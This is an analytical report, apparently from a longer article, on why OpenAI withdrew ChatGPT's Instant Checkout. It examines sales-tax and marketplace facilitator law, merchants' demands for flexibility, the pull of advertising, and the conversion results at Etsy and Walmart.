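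The shortage of merchants can explain part of the result. Etsy is strong in vases, keychains and gifts, but someone who asked ChatGPT for running shoes or a replacement kettle would have found little there. Many Etsy products are also one of a kind, so shoppers have more reason to check photographs and seller reviews before paying. Weak sales of handmade goods don't prove that Glossier or Steve Madden would have done badly with a full rollout. Walmart is a better guide to everyday shopping. It offered about 200,000 products, according to Claw Times' summary of CNBC, and its results were disappointing too.

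EMARKETER's *ChatGPT pivots to third-party apps in checkout retreat*, citing The Information, reports that people clicked the "Buy" button less than 1% of the time, compared with conversion rates of 3% to 4% for ordinary online shopping. The click figure presumably excludes products from merchants that OpenAI never connected, since those products had no button. On its face, then, it is evidence of shoppers' reluctance more than of a shortage of merchants.

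But the comparison may be unfair. The 3% to 4% is a share of visits to a shop, and each visit counts once however many products the visitor looks at. The 1% may instead be a share of the times ChatGPT displayed a button; EMARKETER does not specify. If each shopper saw eight buttons and 4% of shoppers clicked one of them, the click rate per button would be only 0.5%, even though these shoppers were as ready to buy as visitors to other online shops.

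## Sales tax and who had to collect it

In February 2026, more than four months after the launch, The Information reported that OpenAI's commerce staff still hadn't decided how the company should handle state sales taxes on purchases made through ChatGPT. The account is secondhand, because Gehan's sources were two people who had talked with those employees. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is having trouble with e-commerce basics like sales tax* (2026) called the two sources "insiders", a stronger description than Gehan's.

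A few weeks after the February claim, The Information reported in its story on the withdrawal that OpenAI had built no system to collect sales tax and pay it to the states. The Decoder and Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* both repeat the claim. A company that leaves sales tax to its merchants doesn't need such a system, so the lack of one was a problem only if the law required OpenAI to collect the tax itself, or if OpenAI planned to sell in a way that would make it responsible.

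In February, Gehan was mostly concerned about the future. In a passage that Shopifreaks quotes, she wrote that ChatGPT would probably need a wider range of goods, including big brands, for its shopping business to take off. That might force OpenAI to process more of each transaction itself, including tax. It could then have to build a tax system and hire compliance staff, and states might audit it if the business became large.

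### Why sales could go ahead without an OpenAI tax system

Shoppers who used Instant Checkout paid sales tax where the merchant charged it, because the merchant's system supplied the tax figure for each order. Before a merchant could go live, OpenAI's launch checklist required it to show that its system returned a tax total once it received a valid address. A merchant that split an order into several parcels had to combine the tax into one figure.

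Tax collection mostly worked for the goods actually on sale. Etsy is a marketplace and collects tax on behalf of its sellers. Walmart's website is also a marketplace where other companies sell, and Emplicit's *State-by-State Guide to Marketplace Tax Collection* gives Walmart as an example of a platform that must collect tax for them. Shopify merchants handled their own tax, but the few that were live in ChatGPT were big brands that presumably sell enough nationwide to be collecting it in most states already.

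But OpenAI had also promised a million smaller Shopify merchants, and many small shops legally don't collect sales tax in most of the states they ship to.

### How states tax online sales

Forty-five states and the District of Columbia have a general sales tax. The seller adds the tax to the price, collects it from the buyer and sends it to the state. The rate depends on where the goods are shipped and what they are. Stripe's *Marketplace facilitators* notes that states often tax clothing, groceries and digital goods differently from other products.

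For many years, online sellers could avoid most of this work. In 1992, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* that a state could not make a business collect sales tax unless the business had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Amazon had no such presence in South Carolina in its early years, so it didn't have to collect tax on sales to people there (Few, 2026, in *Amazon Services, LLC v. South Carolina Department of Revenue*). The National Conference of State Legislatures (2023) says states lost billions of dollars a year in uncollected tax, while local shops that charged it lost business to sellers that didn't.

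In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court overturned *Quill*. A state can now require a business with no premises there to collect sales tax if it sells enough to the state's residents. Tax lawyers call this sales-based connection to a state economic nexus, and each state sets its own threshold for it. The most common is $100,000 in annual sales, and some states also apply a test of 200 transactions. According to Emplicit, a vendor that works with online sellers, the threshold is $500,000 in California and Texas, and New York also requires a minimum number of transactions. The transaction test is becoming less common. Illinois was due to drop it in 2026, according to the tax-news site VATupdate.

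These thresholds protect small sellers. A candle shop that ships fewer than 200 orders a year, worth $20,000 in total, into a state with a $100,000 threshold usually doesn't have to collect that state's tax.

But applying the thresholds only to individual sellers would have left a large gap in tax collection. In 2016, Amazon had about 2.5 million active outside merchants, who made roughly half of the sales on its website. Many were too small for a state to pursue individually. After *Wayfair*, states passed marketplace facilitator laws, which require a platform to collect tax on what other businesses sell through it. The platform's own total usually counts toward the threshold, so a large marketplace has to collect tax even on the candle shop's sales.

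### Whether Instant Checkout was a marketplace

The definitions vary by state, but Aleksandra Bal, who leads work on tax technology at Stripe, identifies two consistent elements. The platform provides a forum where sellers can list or offer goods, and it directly or indirectly collects the buyer's payment and passes it to the seller. In *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), published a week before news of the withdrawal, she argued that an AI app with its own checkout and payment handling would probably meet the definition in many states.

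Bal did not name Instant Checkout, but her description closely fits it. Her employer, Stripe, had built Instant Checkout's payment system with OpenAI. Stripe also sells tax software to platforms, so it benefits when they believe they have to collect sales tax. Still, Bal probably thought her argument was sound, since a Stripe specialist would otherwise have had little reason to publish something so awkward for a partner.

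ChatGPT seems to meet the forum test easily, because it showed products from many merchants and let people buy them in the same window. It had no storefront to browse, but Bal argues that a curated list with a way to buy serves the same purpose.

Payment is the harder question. OpenAI handled the shopper's card details but never the money, because the seller was the merchant of record. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had only passed along a means of payment, as a browser does when it fills in a saved card number.

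This defense gets some support from a March 16, 2026, ruling by Indiana's revenue department that a company supplying auction software and hosting was not a marketplace facilitator. Bloomberg Tax's *Indiana DOR Rules Auction Software Provider Is Not a Marketplace Facilitator* (2026) explains that facilitation required meaningful involvement in the transaction, particularly collecting payments and processing transactions, and that the auction company only provided technology.

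OpenAI did more than that. It chose which products to show, took the shopper's card details and address, set the maximum charge on the payment token, and planned to take a percentage of the sale. The word "indirectly" in the usual definition could easily cover this. Bal adds that a platform may count as a facilitator even when another company processes the payment, if the platform has a contractual role in the transaction.

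OpenAI's contracts might not have relieved it of a duty to collect sales tax, because a company usually can't escape a tax duty by declaring that somebody else has it. Shopifreaks says that OpenAI's terms of service made merchants responsible for their sales through ChatGPT, and argues that many state laws override such terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ordinary users, contain no such clause, so Shopifreaks may have meant separate merchant terms.

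Minnesota is a partial exception. A platform there doesn't have to collect sales tax if the seller provides a copy of its Minnesota tax registration and agrees to collect the tax itself (VATupdate, 2023). OpenAI could have used this rule for large brands, but it would have been of little use for small out-of-state shops that had never registered there.

Two 2026 court decisions show how judges treat a platform that calls itself a go-between. Both concern years before the states had marketplace facilitator laws, so they don't settle how those laws apply to ChatGPT.

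The Wisconsin Court of Appeals ruled in January that the ticket-resale site StubHub owed more than $17 million in tax, penalties and interest for 2008 to 2013. According to Thomson Reuters, the court looked at what StubHub did in each sale. StubHub charged the buyer, took out its fees and sent the rest to the seller, and buyers dealt with nobody else. OpenAI would have had a better case on payment, because the money went straight to the merchant. Its case would have been weaker on whom buyers dealt with, because they completed the whole purchase in ChatGPT.

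The South Carolina Supreme Court ruled against Amazon on March 18, two weeks after the news about Instant Checkout. The state's general sales tax statute applies to anyone "engaged or continuing within this State in the business of selling" goods at retail. Justice Few wrote for the majority that this covered outside merchants' sales on Amazon because Amazon was integral to every sale. Amazon restricted the merchants' prices, set the rules for listings, told its payments affiliate when to charge the customer and handled returns. He considered banks, payment processors and advertisers different because a sale did not depend on any particular one of them.

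Instant Checkout falls somewhere between Amazon and a bank. Merchants set prices, handled refunds and charged the customer, so OpenAI had much less control than Amazon. But every Instant Checkout order had to go through OpenAI. Even in Amazon's case, the court split 3–2. Chief Justice Kittredge argued in dissent that both readings of the statute were reasonable and that the doubt should favor the taxpayer.

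The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Regulation 1684.5. Marketplace Sales* includes using a name or logo to identify the platform as the seller in its definition of branding a sale as the platform's own. The merchant's name on the card statement would help OpenAI argue that it did not brand sales this way, but a platform can be a facilitator without presenting itself as the seller.

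No state appears to have ruled on purchases made through an AI shopping assistant. *What's New in the World of AI and State Tax?* (Eisenstein and Caissie, 2026) found that only Indiana and Illinois had addressed AI chatbots. Both rulings concerned tax on access to the chatbot itself, so neither would have helped OpenAI determine who had to collect tax on goods bought through ChatGPT. Indiana treated access as a nontaxable service, and Illinois treated it as online software, which it also doesn't tax.

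Other technology companies had faced a similar question and accepted the duty to collect tax. Facebook's *US Marketplace Facilitator Laws*, a guide to payments in games, says the company reviewed the laws and concluded that it was a marketplace facilitator in certain places. Bal was probably right that Instant Checkout would have qualified in many states, though perhaps not all. OpenAI could have defended its position, but it would have taken a risk in every state where its sales passed the threshold.

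### What $100,000 of sales would have been worth

Suppose 500 small Shopify merchants each sell $200 worth of goods into one state through ChatGPT in a year. Together they make $100,000 in sales, and OpenAI earns $4,000 from its 4% fee. None of the merchants sells enough in the state to be required to collect its sales tax, so their systems return a tax total of zero.

If the state considers ChatGPT a marketplace, these sales bring OpenAI to a typical threshold. It then has to register with the state, work out the correct tax for each product and address, collect it, file returns, pay the tax, and keep records in case of an audit. There is no public estimate of what this would have cost OpenAI, but $4,000 would not pay for many hours of a tax accountant's time, and would pay for even fewer of a lawyer's.

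The bill could be larger if OpenAI didn't collect the tax. Suppose it sells another $100,000 the following year in a state with a 6% rate. The uncollected tax would be $6,000, which is $2,000 more than OpenAI's $4,000 fee on those sales. OpenAI could hardly go back to thousands of shoppers and ask each for a few dollars, so it would probably have to pay the state itself, along with any penalties and interest.

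A state with a 200-transaction test could require OpenAI to register much sooner. Two hundred orders of $50 total $10,000, and the fee on that amount is $400.

South Carolina assessed Amazon $12.49 million in tax, penalties and interest on third-party sales for the first three months of 2016. Amazon's total for three years could exceed $150 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Amazon Stuck With South Carolina Tax on Third-Party Sales* (2026). OpenAI's sales were far smaller than Amazon's, so its bill would have been far smaller too. But the case suggests how much a successful chatbot marketplace might owe if it wrongly decided early on not to collect sales tax and kept to that decision for years.

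Most tax compliance costs don't rise in proportion to sales, so they are a greater burden on a business when its sales are low. If OpenAI had sold $100,000 worth of goods in each of the 45 states with a sales tax, its fees would have totaled $180,000, perhaps enough to pay one or two tax specialists. On $1 billion of sales, the fees would have been $40 million, and a tax department would have been an ordinary expense.

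OpenAI would not have had to write all the tax software itself either, since Stripe and other companies sell it. The design of Instant Checkout posed a harder problem. In OpenAI's sample order, the merchant calculates 30 cents of tax and receives it as part of the $4.30 payment. If OpenAI had been required to send that 30 cents to the state, it would have had to calculate the tax itself, stop the merchant's system from adding it again, and collect the money from the merchant or deduct it from the payment. Any of these changes would have made OpenAI look more like a marketplace and less like the personal shopper it claimed to be.

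OpenAI may also have had to start collecting sales tax before its sales reached the state thresholds. A physical presence in a state still creates a duty to collect, although states can now impose that duty without one. OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, so California's $500,000 threshold probably didn't apply to it. If ChatGPT counted as a marketplace in California, the duty could have begun with the first sale.

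### Why a link to the merchant's site avoids most of this

When a shopper follows a link from ChatGPT and pays in the merchant's own store, OpenAI no longer takes the card details or passes on the order. OpenAI may still meet the forum test, but it almost certainly doesn't meet the payment test. Bal wrote that the merchant is likely to remain the seller for tax purposes, but cautioned that small changes in how a checkout works can alter this.

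The 500 merchants in the example would then be treated as if their customers had come from Google. Each would collect tax only in the states where its own sales required it. OpenAI would not have to register to collect tax, and it would owe nothing if a merchant made a mistake.

Shopify purchases now work this way, but the tax question remains for some other purchases. OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT apps describes a payment window that opens inside ChatGPT, with the merchant's server supplying the tax total. When an app uses that window, OpenAI is again involved in the payment, and a state could raise the same objection.

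### How much tax can explain

Sales tax can't explain why shoppers didn't use the "Buy" button. They saw one total that included any tax due, and they wouldn't have known or cared which company sent the tax to the state. It also can't explain low sales at Etsy or Walmart, which were already collecting the tax.

The sales tax question might explain part of the delay in adding Shopify merchants. The wider opening expected in late January did not happen, and in February OpenAI's staff reportedly still hadn't settled it. The question also mattered most for small merchants, and a cautious legal department could well have wanted an answer before admitting a million of them. But no source has said this happened, and the people who explained the delay gave other reasons.

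OpenAI's other plans suggest that sales tax had not stopped the project by February. According to Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI entering its e-commerce era?*, OpenAI was moving shoppers' card details to storage that didn't depend on a single payment company, and it planned to unveil the new arrangement by the end of March. It probably wouldn't have done this work if it expected sales tax to force the checkout to close.

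Tax is more convincing as a reason for OpenAI not to continue. By early March, few people used Instant Checkout, and expanding it would probably have meant registering in dozens of states, changing how payments worked and risking audits. Sending shoppers to the merchants' own sites avoided nearly all of that. If Instant Checkout had been selling well, OpenAI would have had the money and the motive to deal with the tax, as Amazon and Etsy do.

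## The case that the checkout was too inflexible for merchants

Inflexibility is the only explanation that OpenAI has given in its own name, and it took nearly three weeks to give it. In early March a spokesperson told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that OpenAI was changing its approach "to better meet merchants and users where they are" and that Instant Checkout was "moving to Apps". OpenAI first acknowledged a problem with the product on March 24, when it wrote that the initial version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide".

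On March 11, about 100 companies had ChatGPT apps, but only Instacart, the grocery-delivery company, let people check out inside its app, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*, which summarizes The Information. That exception is doubtful, since Modern Retail reported later in March that Instacart's app sent shoppers to its website to pay. Shopify also sent its merchants an email about people who "complete purchases inside ChatGPT," but OpenAI told Modern Retail (2026) that this only meant people could find products there.

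Neither statement gave sales or user numbers, or defined flexibility. OpenAI came closest to a definition on March 24, when it said it wanted to offer merchants "options for how they convert consumers", meaning how they turn shoppers into buyers. This suggests OpenAI was thinking more of merchants' freedom than of shoppers' convenience.

### What retailers said was missing

The specialty-retail executive who wanted real-time inventory tracking gave the fullest list of missing features. Modern Retail's *How retail executives will be evaluating ChatGPT checkout this holiday season* (2025) reports that the anonymous executive's company was looking into Instant Checkout but did not consider it "ready for prime time". The executive said Instant Checkout also lacked coupons, promotions, customer data collection, a link to the retailer's loyalty program, and store pick-up. Modern Retail repeated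 the list in its March article on what went wrong, so the two articles count as one source for it.

Other people in the industry complained about the limit of one product per purchase. Jason Goldberg, an executive at the advertising group Publicis, told Modern Retail that the limit ruled out retailers that sell 60-item grocery orders or three-piece outfits. Bobby Watts of Ahold Delhaize USA, which owns supermarket chains, said that people buy a basket or a meal and don't go to ChatGPT for bananas alone.

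Instant Checkout allowed only one item per order. Suppose a clothing shop charges $5 for shipping and waives it on orders over $50. On the shop's website, a customer could buy three $20 items in one order with free shipping. In Instant Checkout, the customer would have had to place three orders and pay $15 for shipping, and the shop would have had to pack three parcels. Many customers would have bought only one item or gone to the website instead. Walmart also complained about the one-item limit.

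OpenAI promised at launch to add carts. ACP's developers did not release a dedicated cart feature until April 17, 2026, six weeks after the news of the withdrawal, according to the release history in *Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2025), a copy of the standard's public code repository.

Without coupons and promotions, a shop loses its usual way to clear old stock and win back former customers. A shopper with a 20% discount code has good reason not to pay full price in a chat. ACP had a place for discounts from the start. In the sample order in OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* documentation, the merchant's system returns a discount of zero, and it could presumably have returned a larger one. But the message that opened a checkout session had fields only for the buyer, the items and the address, so a shopper could not have entered a code at that point. The developers added a fuller discount system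 on January 30, less than five weeks before the withdrawal became public. It is unclear whether ChatGPT ever offered it to shoppers.

Brands were struggling to honor loyalty benefits and target discounts because they didn't know who was buying, according to Roshan Sadanani, who works on payments by AI agents at Stripe. In *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, Sadanani explains that most purchases through AI agents work like a guest checkout, in which the customer has not logged in. The shop learns who the customer is only when they press "buy", which is too late to show a member's price. Stripe sells products meant to help with this, but it also built ACP with OpenAI, so it had little reason to exaggerate the system's faults.

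The anonymous executive considered customer data missing, while Goldberg praised OpenAI for a design in which "the seller gets all the customer data". They may have meant different kinds of data. OpenAI said at launch that it would share only the information a merchant needed to complete the order, so a merchant would get a name and a delivery address but would not learn what the shopper had asked, compared or rejected. On its own website, a merchant can also see visits that end without a sale, and can lower the shipping charge if many people leave when they reach it. Sadanani writes that brands selling through AI agents had trouble working out why people abandoned their carts.

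Store pick-up saves a shop the cost of delivery and brings customers into the store, where they may buy other things. OpenAI's sample order offers only standard and express shipping. The protocol's developers released "fulfillment enhancements" in December 2025, which may have included pick-up, but the executive's complaint was fair in October.

Real-time stock availability is the least convincing of the listed complaints about the checkout itself, because out-of-date product feeds caused most of the lost sales. Merchants were anxious about it, though, and one platform asked Stripe whether the stock check was accurate to the millisecond.

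No one has published a survey of which missing features kept merchants out, so the list shows what retailers wanted but not how much each item mattered. The behavior of large retailers gives this case some support. In its March 24 post, OpenAI named Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair as companies that now shared product data through ACP. OpenAI had not named any of them as sellers when it launched Instant Checkout. They were evidently willing to prepare a feed and have ChatGPT recommend their products. Some may have disliked the checkout, though others may have been waiting for OpenAI's approval.

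### Why retailers want to own the checkout

At launch, OpenAI promised sellers "full control of their payments, systems, and customer relationships". The promise was accurate for payments and systems, but the checkout appeared in OpenAI's interface, and merchants had almost no say in what customers saw while ordering.

Retailers use the checkout to sell more. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market-research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a retailer wants to show the customer its other products. "Why would I want to give someone else control of my customer base?" he asked. In his view, a shop that only fills single orders from a chatbot becomes a supplier of commodities, because it sells people what they have already decided to buy and can't guide them toward anything else.

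Suppose one in five customers who place a $50 order on a shop's website also adds a suggested item that earns the shop $10 in profit. The suggestions are then worth an average of $2 per order. OpenAI's reported 4% fee on a $50 order is also $2. A shop that moved the sale into ChatGPT would pay the fee and lose the profit from suggestions, so selling there would cost it $4 per order, twice the fee alone.

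Some retailers also earn money by selling ads on their own websites. Brad Jashinsky, an analyst at Gartner, told Modern Retail in October 2025 that Instant Checkout was "a huge risk" for companies such as Walmart and Amazon, because they can't show these ads to people who never visit their sites.

In his March 3 remarks, Finkelstein argued more broadly that a checkout handles subscriptions, inventory, shipping, taxes and merchandising options as well as payment, according to Digital Commerce 360. He was explaining what protects Shopify from competitors, and because Shopify sells checkouts, he has an interest in describing them as hard to copy. But his description fits retailers' complaints, most of which were about things other than payment.

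Etsy's view carries more weight than most because it had used Instant Checkout. A spokesperson told Modern Retail in March that Etsy was working on a ChatGPT app to highlight its sellers and their original items. Etsy expected an app to give it more control over the experience than Instant Checkout's fixed template had. In August its chief product and technology officer, Rafe Colburn, said people who found products through ChatGPT tended to finish their purchases on Etsy's website. He called this "the start of a deeper relationship", according to PYMNTS's *Retailers Steer AI Traffic Back to Own Checkouts* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report.

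OpenAI could have added the missing features by writing more software, but only giving up the checkout would have satisfied merchants who wanted customers to buy on their own sites. The cosmetics chain Ulta Beauty was adding shopping carts and its loyalty program to Google's Gemini, which would address two of the main complaints about Instant Checkout, yet it still preferred customers to buy on its own website. "There's always a tax for engaging customers on other people's platforms," said Josh Friedman, who runs Ulta's online business.

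Companies were cautious even with apps they controlled. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026), based on interviews with app makers, reported at the end of March that partner companies had limited what their ChatGPT apps could do. This suggests that a more flexible Instant Checkout would still have met resistance.

But retailers give up control when the sales are large enough. Friedman compared AI platforms to Google search and Facebook, where shops complain about the cost and pay it anyway. Instagram discontinued an in-app checkout in 2022, and some brands said at the time that its shopping features had brought in little of their revenue. TikTok Shop, which also sells inside a social media app, more than doubled its revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to Modern Retail. A link to the merchant's website can also lose sales, according to Sadanani,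 who warns that any extra step can put off a customer who was ready to buy. If Instant Checkout had brought in many new customers, retailers would probably have accepted more of its limits.

### Whether "flexibility" was a polite word for low sales

A company that withdraws an unpopular product has an obvious reason to talk about flexibility instead of sales. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's agentic commerce ambitions get a reality check* argues that the technical problems were serious but solvable, so the retreat was "more likely a pragmatic response" to weak adoption by retailers and shoppers. This is the judgment of outside analysts who had read The Information's report but had no figures from OpenAI.

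An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company was giving priority to search and product discovery, the parts of shopping that had been most popular with ChatGPT users, PYMNTS reports. This implies that checkout was less popular, which is consistent with Etsy's account of low sales.

However, the complaint about flexibility came before OpenAI had any bad results to excuse. The anonymous executive, Goldberg and Watts all described the missing features in October 2025, within a month of the launch. OpenAI knew about at least one limit on the first day, since it promised to add carts.

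Both accounts can be true, because a checkout without carts or coupons will sell less than one that has them. They differ on whether better features would have saved Instant Checkout. OpenAI could have kept it open for a few more months while adding carts, but chose not to. It may have concluded that shoppers still wouldn't have bought enough, or that big retailers still wouldn't have joined. In either case, the "flexibility" explanation would be true but would leave out the main reason for stopping.

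### Whether OpenAI chose advertising instead

OpenAI may instead have decided that it could earn more from advertising products than from selling them. It announced on January 16, 2026, nearly seven weeks before the news about Instant Checkout, that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Analysts had seen ads and sales as alternatives from the beginning. Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout*, written at the launch, predicted that income from sales would let OpenAI put off selling ads.

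The sums involved make the idea plausible. Internal OpenAI documents that leaked in April 2025 projected $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029. Modern Retail takes the phrase to mean advertising, though it could also cover fees on sales. At a 4% fee, OpenAI would have needed $25 billion of sales through ChatGPT to earn $1 billion, and $625 billion to earn $25 billion, far more than all of Shopify's merchants sold in 2025. Advertisers, by contrast, pay to reach people whether or not they buy anything in the chat.

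Press reports that connect the retreat to advertising mostly describe the retreat's consequences. Search Engine Land wrote that ads on product discovery "could become even more important" if purchases happened elsewhere. The Decoder expected users who don't pay for ChatGPT to see more ads, because OpenAI was losing commissions it had counted on. Neither reported that OpenAI had closed the checkout in order to sell ads, and no source inside the company has said so.

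Advertising was also doing badly when OpenAI withdrew the checkout. Advertisers received almost no data on how their ads performed and had to buy them through phone calls and spreadsheets, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Admits Commerce And Advertising Are Not Easy*, which relays a consultant's summary of The Information's reporting. Executives at two agencies said they could not prove that the ads had helped their clients' businesses at all. OpenAI therefore did not drop the checkout for a business that was already succeeding, though it may still have believed in the long-term prospects of ads.

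OpenAI could charge merchants both for advertising and for sales, as Amazon does. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an account of the first ad tests, lists advertising and e-commerce among OpenAI's planned sources of revenue, along with subscriptions and developer fees. One retail technology executive told Modern Retail in October 2025 that ChatGPT would need its own advertising network before retailers widely adopted it as a place to sell.

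If OpenAI did choose advertising over transactions in March, it was pursuing both by November 2026. By then it offered ads in ChatGPT to all Shopify merchants in the United States, according to Zipify, a software vendor. In November it also released ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents pay merchants after the user approves. "We're now helping people complete purchases," the company wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's product work on monetization and payments, called this the "next step" after product discovery, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

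## What sales at Etsy and Walmart say about the cause

Of the retailers that joined Instant Checkout, only Etsy and Walmart appear to have described their results publicly. Both had plenty of goods on sale and already collected sales tax, so their results mainly help show whether the checkout was badly designed or shoppers did not want to pay in a chat. Neither company has said how many orders it received through the feature or how much those orders were worth.

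### What Etsy disclosed

Etsy (2025) first described its results on an earnings call on October 29, a month after the launch. Josh Silverman, then its chief executive, said the partnership had produced "a spike in purchases", but from "a very, very small base". Instant Checkout had no earlier sales, so the base was presumably the purchases people were already making through ChatGPT's links, and some of the spike may have come through those links too. Silverman added that visitors from AI agents bought at a higher rate than visitors from search engines, but cautioned that the data set was still very small.

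Etsy had given the feature a good start. Silverman said its feed to OpenAI contained the "substantial majority" of its products. Etsy paid OpenAI's commission itself, so its sellers had no reason to object to the fee. Buyers saw Etsy's logo and some information about the seller, and Etsy sent them an order confirmation, which should have eased worries about who was behind the sale. The holidays were also coming, and Etsy and Depop, the secondhand-clothing marketplace it then owned, expected combined sales of at least $3.5 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $2.72 billion in the third.

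An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that the company had not seen a large volume of sales through Instant Checkout by March 2026. The spokesperson also said that losing Instant Checkout would not change Etsy's strategy much, which suggests that it was bringing in little revenue.

ChatGPT's links were more useful to Etsy. In the last quarter of 2025, visits from AI agents were about 15 times higher than a year earlier, though still less than 1% of all visits, according to PYMNTS's *Etsy Looks to Agentic AI and Mobile to Restart Growth*. These visitors placed larger orders than average, and many were former customers. Etsy's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* mentions strong growth in this traffic but gives no figure for it or for Instant Checkout sales.

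The traffic figures count visits to Etsy, and shoppers who paid inside ChatGPT didn't have to visit. The figures are therefore evidence about shoppers who clicked through from ChatGPT to Etsy. They make it hard to argue that people wouldn't buy the Etsy products ChatGPT recommended, but they don't show what share of shoppers turned down the "Buy" button.

Low sales at Etsy don't show why Instant Checkout failed, because so few of Etsy's customers came from chatbots. Etsy's marketplace sold $2.5 billion worth of goods in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose AI agents accounted for 1% of that, or $25 million, and a fifth of that spending went through Instant Checkout. The feature would have brought in $5 million, or 0.2% of Etsy's sales. Etsy could fairly call that a small volume, but a fifth of spending by shoppers who came from chatbots would be a respectable share for a checkout that was only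 a few months old.

Etsy had plenty of items available, so a shortage of merchants can't fully explain why Instant Checkout failed to gain adoption. Etsy's low sales are much weaker evidence that shoppers were reluctant to pay in a chat, because the checkout's design may also have contributed. Every order went through as a guest checkout, so regular customers probably couldn't use the shipping discounts and 5% credit that Etsy was testing in its loyalty program.

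### Walmart's trial

Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025, according to Goodwin's *Walmart*, an article for Search Engine Land. That is slightly more than a typical Walmart supercenter carries, but only 0.04% of the nearly 500 million items that Walmart and its outside sellers offer online. Shoppers had many products to choose from in ChatGPT, but might well not find the particular item they wanted. Neither Walmart nor OpenAI has explained how they chose the 200,000.

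Danker, the executive in charge of Walmart's AI work, discussed the feature at the Morgan Stanley conference on March 4, 2026. Walmart's transcript, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), confirms that he said the feature would be gone by "this time next month", as Claw Times reported. He called it "the most rudimentary version" of shopping through a chatbot. His session began about two hours before The Information published its report on the withdrawal, so Walmart had evidently already decided to leave.

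Danker gave the investors no conversion rate, but he said that purchases in ChatGPT were "additive", meaning that they came on top of what people already bought from Walmart. Later in March, he told WIRED that sales had been disappointing and that purchases inside ChatGPT converted at one third the rate of click-outs. Goodwin reports that he also called the experience "unsatisfying".

The conversion figure in Modern Retail, Axios and Goodwin comes from this one statement by one executive. Danker was in a good position to know it, but Walmart has not published the data behind it.

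### Separate orders and separate boxes

Danker blamed the limit of one item per purchase. Customers feared that they would "receive five boxes when they actually just want it all in one", he said, according to Modern Retail. Many already had other things in their Walmart carts and didn't want to pay for one item separately.

A Walmart customer might add eggs, bread and detergent to a cart during the week and place the order on Friday. If ChatGPT recommends a protein powder on Tuesday, buying it through Instant Checkout would create a separate order, shipped in its own box and perhaps with its own delivery charge. If the customer follows the link instead, the powder goes into the cart with everything else. Even a customer who is happy to pay in a chat could therefore have good reason to check out at Walmart.

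Danker's earlier remarks to investors fit this account. He said that Walmart's customers tend to add to their carts throughout the week and that most orders come from paying members. He promised that Sparky, the Walmart shopping assistant due to replace Instant Checkout, would combine everything into one order and recognize members, giving them better fees and prices. The promise implies that Instant Checkout did neither. If so, some members may have faced a delivery charge in ChatGPT that they would not have paid on Walmart's site.

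The explanation is plausible, but Danker didn't say how Walmart knew what its customers feared. Walmart could have checked by comparing shoppers with empty carts to those with full ones. If the fear of extra boxes was the main problem, people with empty carts should have bought in ChatGPT almost as readily as on the website. Walmart hasn't released such a comparison.

The explanation also works less well for Etsy, because its sellers generally ship their own goods, so three items from three sellers arrive in three boxes however the buyer pays. The one-item limit should therefore have hurt Etsy less than Walmart, but outsiders can't check this because Etsy has not published a conversion rate for Instant Checkout.

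### Why the threefold gap may mislead

According to Modern Retail, Walmart compared products sold inside the chatbot with different products that shoppers had to click out to buy. Some products sell better than others anywhere, so differences in the products, rather than the checkout, could explain part of the gap.

Suppose phone chargers have a conversion rate of 4% and sofas 1%, wherever the shopper pays. If 80% of the shoppers who click out to the retailer's site are looking at chargers and 20% at sofas, their overall conversion rate is 3.4%. If 5% of Instant Checkout shoppers are looking at chargers and 95% at sofas, theirs is 1.15%. The click-out rate is about three times as high, even though the checkout didn't affect anyone's decision to buy.

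Only an extreme difference in product mix would produce a gap this large. If the Instant Checkout shoppers were split evenly between chargers and sofas, their rate would be 2.5%, and the click-out rate would be only about 1.4 times as high. Product mix alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it could easily explain some of it. If Walmart instead put its easiest products to sell into ChatGPT, the checkout itself did even worse than the figure suggests.

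Danker's remarks show that Walmart customers bought different things depending on how they shopped. People who used the search box in Walmart's app mostly bought groceries such as bananas, bread, milk and eggs. Those who asked Sparky in the app often bought phone chargers and tires. In ChatGPT, the two most popular purchases were vitamin supplements and protein supplements. Danker guessed that many of these purchases began with a question about GLP-1 weight-loss drugs rather than a plan to shop.

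It is unclear which checkout the supplement buyers used. Digital Commerce 360 connects their purchases to Sparky, and Danker said that Walmart had "recently launched Sparky inside of ChatGPT". But minutes later he described Instant Checkout as the version people were seeing that day and Sparky as its replacement. Most of the purchases probably went through Instant Checkout or links. A best-seller list that combines the two can't show how the products bought through each differed.

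The shoppers may also have differed, since they were not randomly assigned to pay in the chat or on the website. Someone who follows a link to Walmart may already have an account, a saved card and items in the cart. That shopper is more likely to buy than someone who came to ChatGPT with a question about a diet, and would probably have been more likely to buy in the chat too.

The comparison also depends on whom Walmart counted. A conversion rate for click-outs normally covers only people who have followed a link, and most people who see a product never do. If the rate for Instant Checkout covered everyone who saw the product, the comparison was heavily biased against it. Suppose 1,000 people see a product with a link, 100 click, and three buy. The conversion rate is 3%. Another 1,000 see a product with a "Buy" button, and ten buy it in the chat. Their conversion rate is only 1%, but the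 button has sold more than three times as much as the link. If Walmart counted only people who tapped "Buy", this objection does not apply. None of the published accounts says which group it counted.

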